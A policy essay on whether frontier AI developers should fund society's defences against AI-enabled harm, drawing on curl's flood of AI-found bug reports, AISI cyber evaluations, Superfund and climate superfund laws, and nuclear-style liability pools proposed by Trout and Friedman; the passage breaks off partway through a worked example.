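# Making AI developers pay for society's defences: levies, polluter-pays funds and liability pools

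## Why the cost of defence falls on others

Several proposals in AI policy would make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay part of what everyone else spends on guarding against misuse of those models. Hospitals, for example, replace old software, water utilities hire security staff, health agencies prepare for outbreaks, and volunteers fix the free software that much of the internet runs on. Supporters and opponents mostly agree that society needs more resilience, but they disagree about who should pay for it. Resilience here means the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI once a capability is widely available.

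### The bill at curl

The burden of defence is clearest in computer security, where one small software project, curl, has documented it almost week by week. curl is a free program for moving data across networks. Its code is open source, so anyone may read it, copy it and build it into a product without paying. Phones, cars, televisions and printers contain it, and Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2025 Stenberg and six volunteers received 181 reports of bugs or security flaws, roughly as many as in the previous two years together, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). By May 2026 the rate had doubled to more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure*.

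The reports were also good, and people were making them primarily with AI, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. Good reports take more work than bad ones. A maintainer can throw out nonsense quickly, but a plausible report requires them to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, trace when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory, and agree all of this with the finder and the rest of the team. Even offers of help create work. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and left the maintainers a list of twenty-two issues. They had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

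Each newly published flaw creates work for the software's users as well as its maintainers, because users have to find out which of their applications contain the affected code. Staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked the curl project to upgrade an outdated copy of its library that their scanner had found on their Windows machines. Stenberg (2026) replied that he couldn't, because thousands of applications install their own copies and only the firm that built a given copy can safely replace it. The power company would have to find out which application had installed the copy.

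Very little money flows the other way. Apple has shipped curl with its computers since 2001 but has never sponsored the project or bought support from it, which Stenberg calls Apple's "choice and right". Heise's *Comment*, an opinion piece on overworked open-source developers, found that Airbnb gave between $100 and $500 a month, the same as a British cleaning company, and did not find OpenAI or Anthropic among the listed sponsors. The list does not cover all of curl's funding, since support contracts also pay for some people to work on it full time.

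Throughout July 2026 the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports and continued support only for paying customers. No new customers signed up. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) concludes that commercial users were not worried. That may be right, but they may equally have expected to get the fixes free in August anyway, and one month's result cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

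Stenberg readily points out that curl benefits too, since every valid report ends in a fix. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview first scanned the code, it found one low-severity problem. The October release fixed twenty-two vulnerabilities that were in the code before any model found them, including one serious enough for the maintainers to bring the release forward.

### Externalities and public goods

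An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity creates for people who have no part in the decision. The curl case has both. An AI company sells access to a model and a researcher uses it to find a flaw. The owners of billions of devices get safer software, while a handful of maintainers do the extra work. Much of the later disagreement stems from whether this is described as pollution, in which case whoever created the capability should pay, or as an unpaid service to the public, in which case whoever benefits from the safer software should pay.

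The fix is a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can practically keep non-payers from using it. Public goods tend to be underfunded because each beneficiary does better by waiting for another to pay. The curl project can sell only the few services it can withhold from non-payers, such as early warning of a serious flaw or long-term maintenance of old versions.

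In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count cybersecurity among the externalities of AI, along with job losses, privacy, catastrophic risk and electricity prices. Electricity is their clearest case. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A data centre's power use is metered, but there is no equivalent measure of how much of a hospital's security budget one model caused.

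### A worked example

Suppose a developer can release a model that would bring in $500 million and cost $400 million to build and run. The release would also force 10,000 hospitals, utilities and software projects to spend an extra $15,000 each on security, or $150 million in all. The developer would make $100 million, but society as a whole would spend $550 million to get something worth $500 million.

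Now suppose the developer could spend $30 million on safeguards that would cut the outside cost from $150 million to $40 million. It has no financial reason to do so, because its profit would drop from $100 million to $70 million.

A Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, changes that calculation. It equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, and here the unit is one release.

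| $ million | Developer's profit, no tax | Developer's profit, tax equal to outside cost | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Release with safeguards | 70 | 30 | 30 |

With the tax, the developer picks the second row instead of the first, because its profit from each choice now matches the result for society. This requires no rule about which safeguards to use.

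The example favours the tax by treating what customers pay as the whole benefit of the model. If customers value the model at $100 million more than its price, releasing it without safeguards leaves society $50 million better off despite the outside cost. If no safeguards were available, a $150 million tax would then stop a beneficial release. Setting an exact tax therefore requires estimating the benefits as well as the harm, and for frontier models both estimates are currently guesses.

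Under cost recovery, a public body pays for prevention or repair first and then bills the responsible firms, so the charge is based on actual spending instead of an estimate. If a new model exposed a flaw in the control software of 200 water utilities, and a government sent engineers to each at $50,000 a visit, it would have a bill for $10 million and know exactly what the money bought. It would still have to establish which firm was responsible. Regulators sometimes avoid that question by fixing the charges in advance. Ohio's data-centre tariff, which Faivre and Cen describe, makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to twelve years, even if they use less, so that households don't pay for idle power lines. Critics say the protection has flaws.

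A third route is to let victims sue, but a firm that could not pay the full damages is not fully deterred by the prospect of owing them. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. If the same developer has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $50 billion, the expected harm is $500 million. But if the whole company is worth $2 billion, bankruptcy law caps its loss at that amount however strict the courts are, so its own expected loss is $20 million, or 4% of the harm. Spending $100 million to remove the risk would be well worth it for society but not for shareholders.

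### How large the problem has become

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyberattack test, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every run that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. No model had completed even AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April that year.

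The price of each run matters more than the success rate for the question of who pays. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run cost $168 and its fastest about $50. A hundred median attempts would cost under $17,000. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, so an ordinary user of the public product could not simply repeat it. But an organisation planning its defences for the next few years has to allow for attackers who get hold of a similar model without safeguards.

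The number of known flaws has also jumped. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which draws on the main international register of software vulnerabilities, add up to about 109,300 for 2026 by December 5, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. Entries rated "critical", the highest severity, nearly tripled from 2025 to 2026.

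These figures overstate the extra danger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explained in June that some of the rise came from GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and entering old flaws late. Researchers cited there found no increase in the number of flaws that attackers were using or would probably use soon. Their forecast for the year was too low, as the register passed 66,000 in September. Early in November, British officials had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

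Three weeks later, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. So the cost is real and growing, but the newest and strongest models do not directly cause all of it. Owners of vulnerable systems contribute to it too. In *Cyber chief*, a statement from November, the NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

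The developers themselves accept that defenders need more money. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, backed by more than 100 organisations. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among them. The signatories warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months and that hospitals and water treatment plants are at risk. They call on governments to fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget, and on frontier AI companies to provide "significant funding", along with model access, training and hands-on support.

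The letter commits nobody to pay. It contains no sum, deadline or formula for dividing the cost between governments and companies, and an organisation joins by submitting its name for approval. Some signatories have made separate pledges. The letter shows that leading developers consider defence underfunded and think they should help fund it. It does not settle how much they should pay, or whether paying is a duty or a favour.

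### What a payment is for

Payments by developers can deter risky conduct, raise money for defence, or compensate people who have suffered a loss. Advocates often claim that a single scheme can do all three, but these aims conflict.

Deterring risk can conflict with raising steady revenue. In the worked example, the tax successfully leads the developer to add safeguards, which cuts the yield from a possible $150 million a year to $40 million. This is good for society but a problem for a programme that has hired engineers expecting the full $150 million. A flat levy on all frontier developers would bring in steadier money, but it would do little to make anyone more careful because careful and careless firms would pay the same.

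A tax can deter harm even if the treasury keeps the money and a hospital that was attacked gets nothing. Damages reach the victim, but only after the attack, too late to pay for the patch that would have prevented it. And if victims were sure to recover every loss, the owners whom the NCSC accuses of buying cheap technology would have less reason to stop.

Faivre and Cen divide the purposes a little differently. They would tax AI to correct harmful activity, redistribute AI's costs and gains, and fund regulators. Their idea of redistribution is broader than compensation because it includes education and help for displaced workers. Funding for regulators would pay for auditors but need not cover repairs to a water utility's network. A legislature could adopt their tax in full without helping the maintainers of curl. They also warn that firms may pass a tax on to others or move the taxed activity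 abroad, and they want taxation to supplement other rules.

There are roughly four positions on who should pay for defence. Some people propose a levy or a cost-recovery fund modelled on Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, with AI developers paying in place of chemical companies. Others propose a liability pool like the nuclear industry's, in which firms jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay alone. A third group would rely on voluntary programmes, which developers can start at once and adapt as threats change. The fourth would place the cost on taxpayers, as the UK already does in part, or on the companies that sell insecure software and the organisations that run it.

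## The case for a polluter-pays fund modelled on Superfund

The polluter-pays principle holds that people who knowingly create a public cost, and profit from it, should pay to prevent and repair the damage. Climate lawyers have recently applied it to oil and coal. Under the approach described in *State Polluter Pays Climate Superfund Program* (Rothschild, 2025), companies that profited from greenhouse gas pollution would pay part of what a state spends on protection against climate damage. Supporters of an AI version point out that if developers don't pay, hospitals, water customers and taxpayers will, without any share in the revenue.

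In October 2024, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed such a scheme in *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024). He argues that a lab could hold back a model that is likely to help attackers, so if it knowingly takes the risk of releasing it, it should pay when harm follows. If cyberattacks rose noticeably over five years and investigators could trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, the developers of the models involved would receive a bill for part of the public money spent on recovery. Frazier calls the tracing "a big assumption". He would also bill large companies that replace workers with AI too quickly, which goes well beyond the cost of defence.

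He thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it sounds, because so few companies build the most advanced models. At the time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for 45 foundation models (large models that other products build on), and some had more than 100 million monthly users. But popularity is a poor guide to blame, because a chatbot with 100 million users and strict safeguards could easily do less harm than a model with 10,000 users and no safeguards.

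The obvious objection is that the person who misuses a model should be liable for the harm. Frazier replies that a car manufacturer does not pay for accidents that are purely the driver's fault, but does pay for defects, because it could have built a safer car. He argues that labs should not deploy models if they cannot make them resist misuse on a large scale. This is the weakest step in the proposal, because a model that can find software flaws for a maintainer can also find them for a thief. A developer may therefore have no safer version to build, in which case the argument supports a ban on strong coding models more than a fund.

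A more recent proposal keeps the liability but not the fund. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The bill would not cover the everyday costs of patching and monitoring.

### How the 1980 law works

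Congress passed the Superfund law in late 1980, after the discovery of toxic waste sites such as Love Canal, where builders had put houses on an old chemical landfill and residents fell ill. GAO's *Superfund* (2009), an audit for Congress, describes the procedure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores the danger of each reported site. Sites above a threshold can go on the National Priorities List, and the agency or a responsible company then studies the contamination, chooses a remedy, builds it and monitors the result, which can take decades. The EPA may order the responsible companies to do the work, or do it itself and bill them.

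The law raises money in two ways. The first is a set of industry taxes, originally on crude oil and certain chemicals and later also on corporate income, which filled a trust fund. An oil refiner paid by the barrel whether or not it had contaminated anything. The fund let the EPA start work before anyone had established blame, and it covered sites where nobody was left to pay.

The second is liability for particular sites. This liability is strict, so a company that followed the best practice of its day still pays. It is also retroactive, so a company pays for waste it dumped legally before the law existed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that 70 percent of all Superfund liability could come from activities before 1981. Liability is usually joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one responsible company and leave it to recover what it can from the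 others.

Suppose three companies contaminated a site that costs $30 million to clean up. Company A contributed half the waste, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and C has since gone bankrupt. C's $6 million is the orphan share, the part of the bill owed by companies that no longer exist or cannot pay.

| $ million | A pays | B pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | 15 | 9 | 6 |
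| Joint and several, with A and B splitting C's share in proportion | 18.75 | 11.25 | 0 |

Joint and several liability protects the public, but it makes some companies pay for waste that others left, and they resist this. Justice Department officials told GAO that settlements become harder to reach when one of the parties faces bankruptcy.

### What happened to the taxes

From 1981 to 1995 the industry taxes supplied 68 percent of the trust fund's revenue. The taxes expired at the end of 1995 and Congress did not renew them. GAO found that over the next twelve years taxes supplied 6 percent of revenue and general government revenue supplied 59 percent. The fund had $3.8 billion in uncommitted money in 1996 and none by the end of fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*. Companies still paid for the sites where the EPA could hold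 them liable, but ordinary taxpayers had largely taken over from the oil and chemical industries in paying for the orphan sites.

The programme then shrank. *Superfund* (Gómez 2025), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, put annual appropriations at about $2.6 billion in fiscal 1999 and $537 million in fiscal 2024. The second figure exaggerates the decline, because tax money had started to flow again by 2024. But EPA officials did attribute the fall in the number of sites removed from the list each year to shrinking budgets, as well as to the difficulty of the sites that remained. By March 2025, after four decades, the EPA had removed 459 sites as needing no further work, about a quarter of the total, and 1,340 were still active. The record looks better if one counts sites where the main construction was finished, which made up about 70 percent of those outside federal land by 2007.

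Congress brought back the chemical taxes from July 2022 and the oil tax from January 2023. EPA (2025) gives the new oil rate as 16.4 cents a barrel, up from 9.7 cents. Revenue has been steady but lower than predicted. In its budget request, the EPA predicted $2.5 billion for fiscal 2024, but the Treasury collected $1.46 billion. Collections rose to $1.61 billion in 2025, with $1.71 billion forecast for 2026, according to the EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reported that the chemical taxes fell furthest behind.

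The EPA started new cleanup projects at 22 sites in fiscal 2023 and planned 25 more for the following year. It is unclear how much the taxes contributed, because Congress had also given the programme a one-off $3.5 billion. The tax money has also been replacing existing funding. In fiscal 2026 the EPA switched its main cleanup programme from annual appropriations to tax receipts, and the appropriation for Superfund as a whole was down to $283 million. If a levy on AI developers displaced existing funding in the same way, raising $1 billion could give defenders much less than an extra $1 billion.

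The restored taxes are also at risk. In February 2026, three years after the oil tax came back, Republicans in both chambers introduced bills to repeal it (Borst 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*).

### The share that went to lawyers

Superfund is most notorious for its transaction costs, the money spent on arguing about who should pay rather than on cleanup. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon 1994), a study for the research institute RAND, put them at 32 percent of what responsible companies had spent through 1991 and 88 percent of what insurers spent between 1986 and 1989. Together, these came to about $4 billion, or 36 percent of the $11.3 billion that the private sector had spent. CBO's estimate, which includes federal spending, was 27 percent.

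Under Superfund, companies disputed the remedy with the EPA and their shares of the cost with one another. They then claimed on their insurance, and the insurers disputed the claims and sought payment from their own reinsurers. Acton, Dixon and colleagues (1992) found in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* that the cost of these disputes varied a good deal from site to site.

Dixon expected the private share to end up lower, between 23 and 31 percent, and the number of litigation cases filed each year did fall by almost half between 1994 and 2007, according to GAO. The EPA settled more of them before going to court, and those cases took a median of three months, against nearly sixteen for the rest. Litigation declined partly because there were fewer sites to litigate, but also because the courts had answered most of the basic legal questions. An AI fund would start with all of those questions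 open, so its legal costs would probably be highest in the first years, when defenders most need the money.

Superfund's liability rules produced more than its taxes. By GAO's figures, enforcement through fiscal 2007 produced about $29.9 billion in repaid costs, promised work and other results, while the taxes produced about $19 billion, both in 2007 dollars. The enforcement figure is less certain, because most of it consists of commitments and the EPA's records of their value have gaps. Still, it is evidence that Superfund did more than enrich lawyers.

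### The climate versions

Frazier's direct model was a newer law, Vermont's Climate Superfund Act of 2024. The Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* makes a company liable if it extracted fossil fuel or refined crude oil at any time between 1995 and 2024 and its products account for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases. Liability is strict. Unlike the 1980 law, however, it is proportional, so unrelated companies do not cover for each other. The formula is

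company's bill = cost to Vermont × (emissions from the company's fuels ÷ emissions from all fossil fuels extracted or refined in the period)

If Vermont's cost came to $2 billion and a company's fuels produced 3 percent of the emissions, the company would owe $60 million. It could pay $12 million within six months and then $6 million a year for eight years. The state calculates emissions by multiplying fuel volumes by standard federal factors, and it can adjust a refiner's bill so that two companies don't pay for the same barrel. As written, the formula seems to count fuel from producers that are too small or too remote from the state for Vermont to bill. Vermonters would bear those producers' part of the cost as an orphan share.

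The money may go to flood protection, drainage, home buyouts, stronger power grids and medical care for illness caused by climate change. Much of this is prevention, which makes the Vermont law a closer model for resilience than the federal Superfund. But the process is slow. The state treasurer's estimate of the total cost has been delayed from January 2026 to January 2027, and the first bills should go out around July 2028, according to the law firm Pillsbury's tracker.

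New York's law, signed in December 2024, uses the same billion-ton threshold for the years 2000 to 2024. It fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years instead of calculating the cost first. The state would divide that sum in proportion to emissions, again without having to show fault, as *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) describes.

Two federal courts have now blocked New York's Climate Change Superfund Act. Twenty-two states and several industry associations brought the first case, and Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for them on August 31, 2026, according to Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026). An appeals court had earlier rejected New York City's attempt to recover climate costs from oil companies. Sannes found that the state law imposed the same sort of liability for worldwide emissions, and that the federal Clean Air Act precluded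 it. She also held that billing foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs (Holland & Knight, 2026). On September 23, Judge P. Kevin Castel reached the same two conclusions in a suit by the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law, according to Jones (2026), in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*.

New York is appealing both decisions. Vermont's law faces two challenges, which the judge heard in March 2026 and had not ruled on by early September. Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* notes that the New York City precedent binds that court too. The Supreme Court could change the outlook for these laws in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a suit by a Colorado county against oil companies. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) listed the case for argument on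 October 5. Rothschild (2026) argues that states can still draft climate superfunds that respect earlier precedents.

The main ground of both rulings would not carry over directly to AI, because the Clean Air Act has no close counterpart for AI models. The foreign-affairs ground might carry over if a state billed a developer abroad. Sannes did not decide whether such laws violate due process or amount to excessive fines or takings of property, and an AI fund would face those objections too. A federal fund would at least avoid the conflict between state and federal power. A climate bill pending in Congress would create a fund of that kind, raising up to $1 trillion and making all the companies jointly liable.

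### What an AI fund would have to copy

| Part of the scheme | Superfund | Climate superfunds | A possible AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Toxic substances escape into soil or water | Fuel gives off greenhouse gases | A developer publishes a dangerous capability, or loses control of it through theft |
| Site | A listed piece of land | The whole state | Every hospital, utility or software project that the capability exposes |
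| Responsible party | Site owners and operators, and firms that sent or carried waste there | Producers above a billion tons | Developers above some threshold of capability or use |
| Eligible spending | Study, cleanup and monitoring | Repair and adaptation | Patching, replacing old systems, recovering from attacks, detecting outbreaks |

Parts of the Superfund model fit AI well. Frontier developers are few and rich, and they know more about their models than anyone else. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, just as nobody can put spilled solvent back in the drum. The objection to retroactive liability is also weaker for AI, because leading developers have publicly warned that AI-enabled attacks will spread within months, whereas many Superfund defendants could say they did not know what their waste would do. A fund that charged only for models released after the law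 passed would not be retroactive.

Supporters tend to underestimate the problem with the "site" column. Superfund can bill the present owner of contaminated land as well as the companies that dumped the waste, so a fund that copied this rule would also bill the hospital that ran outdated software. Legislators would presumably exempt hospitals and might well exempt water utilities, but a company that underspent on security for ten years has a weaker claim to have someone else pay for its repairs.

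Measurement is a bigger problem. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and public records show roughly how much fuel each company produced. There is no such unit for the help a model gives an attacker. Jaffe, a lawyer who considers Superfund the worst statute ever written, points out in the critique *Vermont Enacts a Climate Superfund Act* that strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the state must still prove causation. This point applies with more force to AI. How investigators might divide responsibility among several models is a large, separate subject.

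Orphan shares could also be much larger for AI. Imagine that a government spends $100 million helping hospitals recover from attacks and concludes that 40 percent of the damage involved the models of three domestic developers. The rest involved open-weight models from foreign companies or from developers it cannot identify. Under proportional liability the government would collect $40 million, while under joint and several liability it would collect all $100 million, and the three developers would pay $60 million for harm done with their competitors' models. British officials have found that attackers often use cheap open models, so a split like this is plausible. Charging the domestic companies for harm done with other companies' models would also give them a reason to keep their own models closed, or to move abroad.

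Unlike pollution, an AI model may also help defend against the harm it causes. Solvent in groundwater helps nobody. The Superfund taxes have always fallen on useful products such as oil, but burning oil does not build flood walls, while the model that exposes a hospital's software to attack may also repair it. A fund that billed the developer for the extra hours of curl's maintainers, and gave no credit for the safer software, would charge it for some of the work that resilience requires. Supporters could answer by charging for net cost, but that would require a second estimate about as hard as the first.

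Finally, Superfund mostly pays for damage that already exists. GAO observed that Congress designed the law to respond to contamination, not to regulate the activities that cause it. Cleaning up a contaminated field usually still helps after a ten-year lawsuit, but a hospital needs its software patched before an attack. Vermont will have taken about four years from enacting its law to sending its first bill, whereas AISI's simulated networks went from unbeaten to fully beaten between April and December 2026.

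Industry taxes handle this much better than liability does, because they raise money before anyone has proved who is responsible. But a flat tax charges careful and careless developers the same, so it falls short of making the polluter pay. Supporters of an AI Superfund would have to decide how much accuracy in assigning blame they are willing to give up for speed.

Frazier anticipated much of this. He wrote that the scheme will work only if the burden on each company "can be fairly and accurately determined", called this "a big if", and advised lawmakers to watch Vermont before drafting anything. Two years later, Vermont has not put a figure on its costs. New York named a figure, but courts stopped it from collecting. Even if Vermont wins, AI lawmakers would still have no countable quantity like the ton, which Vermont's formula depends on.

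## The case for a shared liability pool modelled on nuclear insurance

A liability pool deals with one disaster at a time and charges the rest of the industry only for what the responsible firm cannot pay, so there is no need to divide a whole country's defence bill among developers. Supporters argue that a company with $15 billion should not be free to risk a $40 billion disaster and leave its victims to absorb the difference. Its competitors earn money from the same kind of work and understand the danger better than most governments do. Having to share the bill gives them a reason to care how careful the company is.

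American nuclear operators share a liability pool under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers were not offering.

### How reactor owners insure one another

The Act puts all liability for a nuclear accident on the reactor's owner and in exchange caps the amount. The owner pays through two layers of insurance. The first is an ordinary $500 million policy, which each power plant site must carry however many reactors it has. Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it. A site with a single reactor paid about $1.1 million for its policy in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

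The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which operators pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country owes an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, operators can owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent. There are 95 reactors in the pool, including one at San Onofre that no longer operates.

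| Source of money | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | One policy | 0.50 |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.0 million | 15.01 |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | 0.75 |
| Total for one accident | | 16.26 |

The nuclear industry owes nothing beyond about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider whether victims need more, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

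The second layer holds no money until there is an accident, although people often call it a fund. After an accident, an operator pays at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the whole industry would pay no more than about $2.3 billion a year. This annual cap protects operators from a sudden bill, but victims would have to wait more than six years for the full amount to be collected.

### What the pool has paid

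The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. They also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The total, including legal costs, was about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million that the first layer then provided. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

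Dozens of smaller incidents have led to smaller payments. No accident has ever used up the first layer, so no operator has had to pay a retrospective premium for someone else's accident. Insurers have shown that they can get emergency money to people within days, but we don't yet know whether competitors would pay $15 billion without disputing it.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan gives some idea of how a larger accident would test the system. Media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American operators' liability for a similar accident, involving three reactors at one site, would stop at $47.8 billion. Critics call this gap a subsidy, since the industry does not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Defenders answer that victims get a guaranteed source of compensation, probably sooner than through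 an ordinary lawsuit.

### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or what the event damaged, such as a power grid. Developers' liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited, and they would have to carry insurance for it.

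Trout would make developers strictly liable for two reasons. As models act more independently, the businesses using them can do less to prevent accidents, so the developer can prevent them most cheaply. The developer also exposes the public to far more risk than the public creates for the developer. Trout would keep a few defences, such as the victim's failure to limit the damage, which might be used against a hospital that ignored warnings.

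Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer, not the companies that built products on its model. This should mean fewer lawsuits of the kind that consumed so much Superfund money. It also makes better use of insurers' limited capital. If victims could sue ten companies over one accident, each would need its own policy against the same loss.

The cap is the most controversial element. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits every company's liability. A cap set well above what developers could pay themselves, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore give victims more than they can count on now. Without a cap, developers could not afford the premiums. Trout adds that a cap much above about $200 billion would probably not make anyone more careful and would only reduce AI development.

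For example, suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The only precaution that would help costs $60 million a year and would halve that chance. After paying for it, the project would earn $150 million a year, not counting the cost of the remaining risk.

| | Cap of $200 billion | Cap of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability avoided by the precaution | $100 million | $200 million |
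| Does the developer buy it? | Yes | Yes |
| Expected liability that remains | $100 million | $200 million |
| Expected profit | $50 million | −$50 million |

Doubling the cap has no effect on the precaution, but it ends the project. The remaining risk costs society an expected $500 million a year, so the project should continue only if customers and others gain at least $350 million a year on top of the developer's $150 million. Trout believes frontier AI brings large benefits of this sort, but someone who doubts it would see the lower activity as a reason for a higher cap. The argument also assumes that developers run out of useful precautions, and Trout offers the $200 billion figure only as an example.

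### Why insurance would be compulsory

Trout's reasons for making developers buy cover include the judgment-proof problem and a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. The developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Compulsory cover makes them pay a premium every year instead of relying on their own guesses about a distant disaster.

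Insurers might also act as a kind of regulator. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those that do badly. There is some evidence that nuclear insurers judged the danger well. A 1981 study worked backwards from their premiums and found that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government study of the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. When researchers checked against the accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure was closer, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

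That is an impressive result, but reactors change slowly, and an inspector can learn a plant over many years. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months. Insurers have also handled unforeseen dangers badly. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism.

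### How the proposal changed

In a 2025 article, Trout still supports compulsory insurance but changes the main reason for it. Private insurers seem unable to provide any one company with more than about $20 billion of cover. A bill of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, although in mid-2025 it could have bankrupted many AI start-ups, and OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. In Trout's view, the bigger problems are the race for customers, overconfidence, and the fact that safety research and the industry's reputation benefit every firm, whoever pays for them. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but this argument weakens Trout's own earlier case.

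Under the revised proposal, only a few developers would need cover, and only for named catastrophes, but each would need at least about $2 billion. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's view of the risk.

Few insurers would sell this cover willingly. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that some might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that the market would fail for limits much above $500 million. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with $1.1 million for the same amount at a single-reactor nuclear site. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, it could make the insurance industry provide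 cover jointly, at a higher price.

### Friedman's version, with rivals as guarantors

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) applies the second nuclear layer to AI companies. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover a failed competitor's claims.

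Nuclear operators pay equal amounts for each reactor, but Friedman would make riskier AI developers pay more. A formula could estimate risk from the computing power a firm uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American bank regulators set deposit insurance charges in a similar way.

Suppose a developer, A, causes $40 billion of damage and can pay $15 billion. Three competitors owe the other $25 billion. As a simple formula, take the average of each competitor's share of the three firms' training compute and its share of their AI revenue:

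competitor's bill = $25 billion × (share of compute + share of revenue) ÷ 2

| | Share of compute | Share of revenue | Bill, $ billion | Bill if C earns a 20% safety discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 40% | 11.25 | 12.10 |
| C | 30% | 40% | 8.75 | 7.53 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 5.00 | 5.38 |

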